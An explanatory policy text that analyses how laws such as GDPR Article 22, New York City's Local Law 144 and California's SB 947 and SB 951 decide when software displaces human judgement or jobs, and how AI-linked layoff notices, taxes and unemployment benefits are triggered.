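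Outside evaluators can check judgements that registration cannot settle. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with its conclusion, but noted that only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other dangers. They suggested letting an outside assessor see the unpublished data and report its conclusions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

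Such checks matter most for results close to a threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in which other analysts re-examined data from social and behavioural studies. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original numerical estimate only 34% of the time.

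## Rules that apply when a system replaces human judgement

Some laws apply when software takes over a decision that a person used to make, such as whom to hire, dismiss or lend to. The duties they impose (a notice, an audit, a right to human review) depend on how far the software has displaced the person.

Such a law can rest on two different counterfactuals: whether the outcome would have been different without the software, and whether a person would have made the decision. If a bank's software refuses loans to everyone who earns less than $30,000, and clerks used to apply the same limit by hand, the software has replaced the clerks without changing any outcomes. When a recruiter reads every application but uses a software score to decide close cases, the software changes who gets hired even though a person still makes the decisions.

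### "Solely" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Because "solely" concerns who makes the decision, a firm can try to avoid the article by adding a human reviewer, even one who would have decided differently without the software.

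Regulators and courts have resisted the use of token human review to avoid these rules. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities warn firms against fabricating human involvement and expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic.

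In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores automatically but argued that it made no decisions because banks decided whether to lend. The court reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

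The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. That shows a strong association but not what the banks would have done without the score. They might have refused most of the same people after reading their payment histories. The ruling does not require a comparison with what would have happened without the score, and it leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

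### "Substantially" in New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Since July 2023, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500.

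Under the city's rules, a tool "assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached from other evidence.

An employer can therefore avoid the law by giving the software and the interview equal weight, even if the software still determines the ranking. Suppose interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 points, while the software's scores range from 10 to 90. A candidate with 90 from the software and 70 from the interviewers averages 80. A candidate with 40 from the software and 80 from the interviewers averages 60 and ranks lower, although the interviewers preferred the second candidate.

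California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, cover software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means making a significant decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who just clicks "approve" doesn't meet these conditions, but a conscientious reviewer can, even if the output influences them every time.

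### Colorado's move from "could" to "did"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, a phrase that courts also use in injury cases. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system only had to assist in a decision and be capable of altering it. A score that could have altered a decision would meet that test even if it didn't.

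The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The governor signed its replacement in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test is openly counterfactual, but the rest of the definition is less strict. It lists scoring, ranking and recommending as ways to affect an outcome, and ends with "otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. A lawyer could argue that changing the process is enough, even if the outcome stays the same.

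The state's attorney general has to turn this into something firms can apply. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Under both, the department would presume material influence if the output concerned the person being decided on, the decision-maker saw the output or received data screened using it, and the decision agreed with the output. The firm could then try to prove otherwise.

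The standards differ in what counts as proof. Under Standard 1, a factor is minor only if its impact is trifling. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. That record is about as close as any rule can come to observing Y(0), the outcome without the system, because the same person judges the same file with and without the score. It is still imperfect, because a reviewer who knows a score is coming may make the first judgement carelessly, and a firm could encourage that.

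Under Standard 2, a factor can be minor if other information played a significantly larger role. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing that someone with enough knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome. If a borderline applicant's file would support either answer, a reviewer might read all of it and then decide based on the score. The firm would have good evidence for its rebuttal even though the software changed the result.

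Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft in October. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed that choice but objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. The objection is logically sound, but somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and a firm that designs the process and keeps the records can explain a decision more easily than the applicant it rejected.

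### SB 947 and the reviewer as a duty

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes it as a response to the governor's 2025 veto of an earlier bill, SB 7. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the state's union federation sponsored SB 947 and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties.

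Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from July 2027 an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, and must tell the employee in writing that it did so. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, the employer may not use it. SB 947 thus makes human review part of compliance, whereas under the GDPR or California's privacy regulations, having a human reviewer can mean that the rule does not apply to the firm.

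The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for three hours, the software will flag the worker, and a manager who checks the scanner log will find the same three idle hours. Personnel files and witness interviews would be better evidence, but the law makes them optional.

SB 947 does not define "primarily". Once somebody proves that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the burden of proof shifts to the employer, who must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The quoted phrase omits "termination". The wording looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, because CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed "deactivation" from the bill's official summary in a late amendment. Employers could still argue that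 the burden does not shift in dismissal cases.

The table applies each law to the same test case, in which a qualified reviewer with full authority reads the whole file and always agrees with the software.

| Law | Key wording | Does the law apply in the test case? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" | Probably not, unless the firm draws strongly on an outside score | In force |
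| NYC Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Only if the output outweighs each other criterion or overrules people | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 | "substantial factor" | Yes, if the output could alter the decision | Repealed |
| Colorado, 2026 | "materially influence" | Presumed under the draft rules, but the firm can rebut this | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" | No | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
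| California SB 947 | "solely", "primarily" | Yes, if the employer relied primarily on the output | Starts 1 July 2027 |

### How often reviewers follow the machine

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased recommendations affected 528 people screening job applications. Without AI, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Because the experiment included decisions made without AI, it measured how much the recommendations changed people's choices as well as how often people agreed with them.

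Records from real offices usually lack that comparison. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. But people do not always defer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

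A reviewer's high rate of agreement with the software does not by itself show that the software changes decisions. Suppose a reviewer agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100. The software changed two of those decisions if the reviewer would have reached the same answer without it in 93 of the 95 cases, but 35 if the reviewer would have done so in only 60.

Firms could measure a system's effect on decisions more easily than biologists can measure uplift, because firms make the same kind of decision thousands of times. A lender could hide the score from reviewers in a random 5% of cases. If reviewers refuse 40% of applicants when they see the score and 30% when they do not, the score raises refusals by 10 percentage points. This figure is an average, so it would not identify which applicants were refused because of the score. None of the laws in the table requires such a test.

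Firms also have a financial reason to keep reviews cursory. A reviewer who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. California's privacy regulations require the reviewer to analyse the information, which should rule out the most cursory reviews, but an outsider would need the firm's internal records to identify them.

### Null compliance in New York City

Local Law 144 shows what can happen when firms judge for themselves whether a rule applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13.

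Given these figures, the compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published the required audit did. An employer that posted nothing might have broken the law, used no software, or decided that its software did not "substantially assist or replace" anyone. The law did not require employers to announce or explain that decision, so the investigators could not tell whether an employer had broken the law or was not covered by it, a result they called "null compliance".

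Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects members of one group by the rate for the most favoured group, so rates of 40% and 50% give 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool and published nothing. That would be adverse selection, as when carbon-offset projects join a scheme whose baseline favours them.

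The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one violation among 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the auditors criticised the handling of complaints and the lack of proactive enforcement, and that the city agreed to adopt most of their recommendations. Better inspections would help, but inspectors would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives its software.

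The newer laws could run into the same difficulty. Colorado requires "deployers" to keep records for three years, but defines a deployer as a business that uses a covered system. A firm that decides its software has no material influence can conclude that it doesn't have to keep the records needed to check that decision. SB 947 requires a notice only when the employer relied primarily on a system, so a dismissed worker who receives no notice cannot tell whether the employer used a system. The burden of proof shifts to the employer only after somebody has discovered that it used one.

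### Covering any use in a listed decision

Lawmakers could drop the counterfactual test and cover any use of software in a listed kind of decision, such as hiring or lending. An inspector would then need to establish only that the firm made such a decision and that software produced an output about the person. The inspector could usually establish both from purchase records and system logs, without having to determine what the reviewer was thinking. California's civil-rights rules on automated employment systems come close to this, since they cover software that makes an employment decision or facilitates a person's decision. The rules have been in force since October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

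A hiring law without a test of influence might be so broad that it covers a spell-checker a manager uses on a rejection letter. Colorado's wording is narrower, but CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, still warned that ambiguities in the law could disrupt routine business and asked the state to exempt general-purpose AI tools where a person keeps full authority over the decision.

A list of exceptions can remove such cases, but people can then dispute what the exceptions cover. Colorado's law exempts calculators, spell-checkers and tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a summary can affect a decision more than a score does. If it leaves out an applicant's only relevant job, the recruiter may reject someone they would have accepted after reading the full application, and the firm can still argue that the tool only summarised.

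The extra breadth of a rule that covers every use of a system matters more when the duty is expensive. Suppose a firm uses software in 10,000 decisions a year and the software changes 200 of them. A one-line notice in every case would cost little, while a full human reconsideration of every case might cost more than the software saves. Lawmakers could therefore require notices and record-keeping for any use, and reserve expensive duties for decisions that the software probably changed. The records would then be available to help identify those decisions.

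SB 947 already splits its duties in a similar way. However much an employer relies on a system's output, it may not use software to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, or to punish workers for exercising their legal rights. It must corroborate a decision, notify the worker and describe the worker's own data on request only when it relies "primarily" on the output.

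## Layoff notices, taxes and benefits tied to jobs lost to AI

New York, California and Connecticut have changed their layoff notices to find out when AI replaces workers, and members of Congress have proposed taxes, as well as benefits for the workers affected. Some of these rules and proposals depend on whether AI caused a job loss, while others depend on the unemployment rate, regardless of why it rises.

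### Asking employers for the cause

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice before a plant closing or mass layoff. Several states have their own versions. In March 2025 New York's labour department added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The form asks employers who tick the box to name the technology.

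The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation. In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported no notice that cited AI.

If each employer had just a 5% chance of ticking the box, independently of the others, the chance of all 160 boxes being blank would have been less than one in 3,000. So either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs, or employers are not reporting it. As the National Law Review points out, New York never amended the law itself, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, and whether to tick the box if automation was only one of several reasons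 for the layoffs.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect in October 2026. As Giella describes it, employers' notices must address whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Connection is a looser test than causation, so the requirement could cover a firm that dismisses staff to pay for its AI software.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require reports every quarter instead of only before a mass layoff. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due to" AI, as well as the people they had hired or were retraining because of AI and the posts they had decided not to fill. The labour department could extend the requirement to large private companies, and would publish the data along with regular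 estimates of the net effect on jobs. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

Counting hires and unfilled posts is an improvement on a layoff notice, because a company can shrink without dismissing anybody. But the bill does not define "substantially due to", and it sets no penalty of its own for a wrong or missing report.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a Republican discussion draft from the Office of Representative Obernolte, would change the WARN notice. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an employer would have to state when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, describe the AI, and give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses due to it. An estimate is more useful than a ticked box, but an employer reluctant to tick a box may also be reluctant to give a percentage.

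With the Republican Ted Budd, Warner has also proposed a way to avoid relying on employers. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), AI providers would voluntarily share statistics on how people use their systems. These statistics could show that insurers' use of AI for claims work had tripled, but not whether any claims clerk had lost a job. The data must not identify an employer, so no rule could use them to impose a duty on a particular firm.

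### Why the form and the press release disagree

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Giella reported that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 2.6 times the number attributed to AI in the same months of 2025.

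The Challenger and New York records can both be accurate. Challenger counts jobs nationwide, while New York counts notices, and a single technology company can announce tens of thousands of cuts at once. The two periods also overlap only in part. Still, employers blame AI for a fifth of the cuts in Challenger's record and for none in New York's.

Who reads each statement helps explain the difference. A layoff notice goes to the workers, the state and local officials. An employer that admits to automation there gains nothing and may attract a union campaign or questions from legislators. But investors may be happier to hear about automation than about falling sales. When the payments company Block cut about 40% of its staff in February 2026, its founder Jack Dorsey wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller teams, had made a new way of working possible.

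The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), a California bill analysis, cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". A website's poll is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it supports the suspicion that announcements overstate AI's role. The New York form probably understates it, so the truth may well lie between the announcements and the form, which leaves a very wide range.

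Some layoff announcements also involve AI even though no work was automated. The same analysis cites reports that Oracle laid off 30,000 people to fund AI infrastructure, and that Meta planned cuts partly to offset its spending on AI. Those workers may have lost their jobs because of AI, but an AI system did not necessarily replace them. A rule limited to replacement would leave them out, even though people reading the headlines would naturally count them.

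Employers have more reason to stay silent about AI's role in layoffs when admitting it costs them money. A New York bill, the "automation displacement protection act", would give workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition period with continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. Paying wages for that period to 200 workers who earn $1,500 a week would cost nearly $4 million. An employer that attributed the same layoffs to weak demand would owe none of this unless someone could prove that AI was the cause.

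### California's SB 951

California's legislature spent much of 2026 trying to define a layoff caused by AI. In February, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951, which the state's union federation sponsored.

Legilist's *SB 951* (2026) summarises the bill's May 2026 version, which required 90 days' notice of any technological displacement that affected 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. The bill required a separate notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a job "directly and primarily due to" AI or other automation. "Primarily" suggests that AI must outweigh the other causes, perhaps all of them combined.

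In June the standard became much stricter. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, describes a draft that covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. The hiring notice used the same phrase. The draft was inconsistent, because it required an employer whose layoffs AI had caused in whole to list the ones that were "substantially" due to AI.

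The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that sole causation is nearly impossible to prove. A law that required sole causation would have applied to almost none of the group's members, so this was an odd objection from an opponent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that probably no layoff would be due to AI alone, and in July the bill's author accepted a change to "caused in whole or in substantial part".

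The business group supported its objection by saying that no employer in New York had attributed layoffs solely to AI. But employers there are asked only whether technology contributed to the layoffs, and they declined to report even a contribution. California's looser wording therefore removes a legal obstacle to reporting, but employers still have their reasons for not reporting.

#### What the enacted law requires

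The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds to the notice that employers already owe under California's WARN law rather than creating a separate notice for AI layoffs. The WARN law covers sites that have employed 75 or more people in the past year. Employers at these sites must give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more employees within 30 days, close the site, or move it 100 miles or more.

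If automation caused the layoff in whole or in substantial part by "replacing or automating employment positions", the notice must begin "This notice is for a technology displacement". It must also give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, the work that will be automated and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Layoffs made only to pay for data centres do not seem to qualify, because nothing has replaced the workers.

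Several stronger provisions were later dropped. The June draft would have covered contractors and public employers, required employers to name the technology's supplier, and given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs there. The hiring notice was replaced by a study of how AI affects hiring, which the state must report by 1 January 2028. The section on the study expires a year later, but the new notice requirements have no expiry date.

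The text has no start date either. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but Giella gives July 2027. That is when SB 947, signed the same day as this bill, begins to apply.

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the existing size thresholds or penalties. Those penalties, up to $500 a day plus back pay, are for failing to give notice. An employer that gives notice on time but omits the part about AI could argue that the penalties do not apply, and the text does not settle the point.

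An employer can also stay below the size threshold. If the site remains open, an employer that lays off 49 people every 31 days will have cut 196 jobs in about three months without owing any notice. Burns points out that employers can also automate gradually by hiring less and not replacing people who leave, which is easy where turnover is high and may never trigger a layoff law. The New York bill would make it harder to avoid notice in either way, because it counts positions eliminated over 12 months and includes large cuts in hours.

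### One layoff under four wordings

Suppose an insurance company loses a major client the same month it installs software to process claims. It cuts 200 jobs at one site. Without the software it would have cut 120, so the software caused the loss of 80 jobs, or 40% of the total.

Whether each wording covers this layoff depends on whether it applies to the layoff as a whole or to each job.

| Wording | Applied to the whole layoff | Applied to each job |
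|---|---|---|
| "Directly and primarily due to" (SB 951, May) | No, because 60% of the cuts had another cause | Yes, for 80 jobs |
| "Caused in whole" (SB 951, June) | No | For 80 jobs at most, and only if nothing else helped cause their loss |
| "Caused in whole or in substantial part" (SB 951, enacted) | Probably, if 40% is substantial | Yes, for 80 jobs |
| "Contributed" (New York's form) | Yes | Yes, for at least 80 jobs |

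The May wording applied to hiring, so the first row shows what it would have meant for layoffs. In that row, the choice of unit matters more than the adverbs. Under the enacted version, the employer must first decide whether automation caused a substantial part of the layoff, then how many individual job losses were substantially due to it.

Even an honest employer could give three different answers to the second question. It could report 80, the number of jobs that would have survived without the software. It could report 200 if the software now does the work of all 200 people. Or it could report none, reasoning that the lost client was the main reason for the layoff and the software only made it larger. The first answer is the counterfactual one, but the law does not specify that "substantially due" has that meaning.

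The example assumes that 120 of the jobs would have been cut anyway. A real company might have a spreadsheet showing the cuts it planned before it bought the software, or it might have decided on the cuts and the purchase at the same meeting. California's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books, which will show who left and what they earned, but not how many would have left anyway. If the company says it would have cut 190 jobs regardless, the software's share falls from 40% to 5%, and nobody outside the company is well placed to dispute that claim.

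The company may also be unable to identify the displaced workers. It may know that it cut 80 extra jobs because of AI, but not which 80 of the 200 people laid off would otherwise have stayed. This is a serious problem if displaced workers receive money that the others do not, though it hardly matters for a quarterly summary.

### The precedent of trade

For decades the United States paid benefits that depended on the cause of a job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered retraining and extra income to workers who lost their jobs because of imports.

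The original test was so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969. Tariff cuts had to be the major reason for the rise in imports, and the imports had to be the major reason for the job losses. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the losses, meaning that they were an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other. California took a few weeks to make the same correction, replacing "caused in whole" with "substantial part."

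Under the 1974 test, workers, their union or their employer could petition the Department of Labor on behalf of a group. Investigators then asked the employer about its sales and production, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. If the department certified the group, its members could apply for help.

In 2002 these investigations took more than 100 days per petition on average, according to the Government Accountability Office, although the legal limit was 60. Congress lowered the limit to 40 days, which is still a long wait for someone with no wages. The average fell below 40 days the following year, so the delays were at least partly due to staffing and priorities.

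The decisions were also unreliable. The US Court of International Trade repeatedly sent rejected petitions back because investigators had accepted employers' statements without checking them. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others. Since the department assigned cases more or less at random, a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on which investigator handled the case. Hyman used that variation to estimate that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000.

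Job losses from AI would probably be harder to investigate than job losses from imports. Imported shirts pass through customs, and the shops that sell them can tell an investigator that they used to buy from the factory that closed. When a company starts using AI to process its invoices, nearly all the evidence is inside the company.

The programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022, but interest in similar programmes continues. The Great American AI Act draft calls for a study of a "Rapid Artificial Intelligence Adjustment Assistance Program", and the PREPARE Act calls for one on rapid retraining for workers displaced by AI. The designers of either programme would have to decide whether officials must investigate each group's case before anyone receives help, as they did under the old programme.

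### Taxes and benefits that follow the unemployment rate

A trigger based on an economy-wide measure, such as unemployment, avoids these investigations. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a tax whose rate rises with unemployment, and a company that sells AI would owe it whether or not anyone could show that its products had displaced a worker. Unemployment affects only the rate, which starts at 3%, so a company with $10 billion in taxable AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year even if every displaced worker had found a better job.

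The bill now before the U.S. Congress uses a measure of unemployment called U-4. Like the usual rate, U-4 counts people without a job who are looking for one, but it also counts those who want a job and have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A severe rise in unemployment might count as one, so the tax could stop just when the jobs programme it pays for needed the most money.

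A tax that does not depend on causes still needs a defined base. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who doubts that anyone can say what counts as one robot or one token. Casar's answer in The American Prospect is that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. In an interview on TaxProf Blog, *The AI Token Tax*, Casar adds that the tax takes the larger of two amounts so that companies cannot escape it by redefining a token. The definition will cause some disputes, but a tax inspector can check token counts against invoices, which is not possible for a claim that a job would have survived without AI.

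*Token Taxes*, a paper on the economic risks of very advanced AI, similarly argues that governments could collect a surcharge at the point of sale and enforce it through the systems they use to oversee computing power.

#### Longer benefits at a stated rate

Senator Ron Wyden's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), released in October 2026, would apply an aggregate trigger to unemployment insurance. It would guarantee at least 26 weeks of benefits in every state. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Workers would not have to explain why their jobs disappeared.

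A threshold of this kind responds late if it uses an average. The bill that Wyden's builds on compared a three-month average of state or national unemployment with a set level, according to the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). Suppose unemployment is 7.5% in March, 8.5% in April and 9.5% in May. The average reaches 8.5% only in May, a month after the monthly rate did. Averaging prevents one odd month from switching benefits on and off, and a month's delay is short compared with the old wait for a trade petition.

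The larger problem is that the 8.5% threshold is very high, so AI could end tens of thousands of careers without triggering the longer benefits. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so unemployment rises by one percentage point when about 1.7 million more people are out of work. The 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 would raise it by less than 0.1 points, even if every announcement was accurate and nobody affected had found other work.

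#### A fund without a displacement test

Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would pay for training and a stronger safety net. In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Kelly's office, one supporter calls the money a "Big Tech tax" and another says the industry will pay. They justify the tax by the jobs that AI displaces, but the charge would fall on the industry as a whole, not on individual companies for each worker they are shown to have displaced.

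AI companies have offered few triggers. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when asked whether they supported the proposed taxes. In October 2025 Anthropic had published policy ideas for discussion that included both token taxes and a version of trade adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes keeping the revenue in a protected fund and deciding how to distribute it once the pattern of job losses is clearer. This avoids writing a bad trigger today, but workers who lose their jobs in the meantime would have to wait for a decision.

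### Causal tests that remain

The bills built on aggregate triggers also contain some causal tests. Casar's tax normally falls on the company that sells the AI, but nobody sells access to an open-weight model that a business downloads and runs itself. In that case, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the business pays the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs".

Suppose an insurer runs a downloaded model to process claims and does not replace 30 clerks who retire. The insurer could say that it installed the model to answer customers faster, and that it would have left the posts empty anyway because business was slow. To collect the tax, someone would have to establish either the insurer's purpose or what its wage bill would have been without the model. A competitor that buys the same service from a large AI company would pay the tax through higher prices, whether or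 not it cut any clerks' jobs. The clause therefore rewards businesses that switch to open-weight models and give reasons other than replacing workers.

Taxing every business that runs an open-weight model would remove the causal test, but the tax would also apply to a small clinic that uses one to transcribe notes. A threshold based on the amount of computing used would exempt most small users, and an inspector could check whether a business had crossed it.

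Wyden's bill ties a benefit to a causal test. Besides the longer benefits, it would create Transition Wages, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption" who want to retrain. Blake reports that the programme could provide up to 26 additional weeks of support. Of the 200 people who lost their jobs at the insurance company, perhaps 80 should qualify, and officials would have to determine which ones.

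The employer's incentives may also depend on who pays. If Transition Wages cost the employer nothing, a sympathetic manager has good reason to blame AI for all 200 losses, but if the law made the employer pay, the same manager would have good reason to blame it for none. A tax on displacement would therefore lead to undercounting and a benefit to overcounting, even if both laws used the same wording.

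### What a rule loses when it stops asking

An aggregate trigger is quick and hard to manipulate. No single employer can noticeably change the national unemployment rate, so employers gain nothing by hiding the reason for a layoff. The trigger also treats workers alike, regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes a similar argument for strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason.

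The drawback is that the rule no longer distinguishes companies that replace workers from those that don't. A hospital that uses AI to read more scans with the same staff would pay Casar's tax at the same rate as a call centre that replaces everyone. Casar's office argues that the tax would still save jobs by offsetting a tax break that companies get when they automate. A higher price for AI should discourage some replacement, but it will also discourage some uses that replace nobody. A tax on displacement itself would be better targeted if anyone could measure displacement well enough to tax it, but the New York form suggests that employers will not volunteer the information needed.

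Aggregate triggers also miss losses that are severe but local. If an insurer closes an office in a town with 8,000 workers and 400 of them lose their jobs, the town's unemployment rate rises by five percentage points. In a state with four million workers, the rate rises by 0.01 points. Those 400 people could have petitioned for trade assistance if imports had caused the closure, but their losses would be too small to set off a statewide trigger. Figures for smaller areas would help, although they are less precise, and one large employer can shift them.

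The cause of a job loss also affects which kind of help makes sense. After an ordinary recession, many employers hire again for similar work, so longer benefits can support people until the jobs return. If software has taken over a claims clerk's work, the clerk may wait 52 weeks and still find no similar vacancy. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement by AI would require other policies as well.

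The state could help unemployed workers without determining why each one lost a job. It could pay basic benefits to anyone out of work and offer retraining to anyone from an occupation in which vacancies had fallen for several years. The state would then pay to retrain some people for reasons unrelated to AI. But mistakes about AI's role would no longer determine who gets basic benefits, and employers could report the cause of a layoff without changing what their former workers receive.

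## How economists estimate the jobs AI displaces

Economists estimate the jobs AI displaces by comparing workers or firms that AI affects strongly with others that it affects less. This method doesn't rely on employers' statements about why they cut jobs, which are unreliable. Most of these studies have found little or no effect on total employment so far. Several have found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations where AI is most useful, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

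### Tasks replaced and jobs lost

Much of this research builds on papers published from 2018 onwards by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They described production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation takes some tasks away from people, which reduces the demand for labour. But it also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain. New technology can also create tasks for people, such as checking a machine's output.

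A simplified version of the model fits in one line:

*jobs after = jobs before × (1 − share of work automated + share of new work) × (output after ÷ output before)*

Suppose 100 people process claims for an insurer. Software takes over 30% of the work on each claim, and checking the software adds back 5%. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs 75 people. If lower prices bring in 20% more claims, it needs 90, and if they bring in 40% more, it needs 105. The software replaces the same tasks in each case, but its effect ranges from a loss of 25 jobs to a gain of five.

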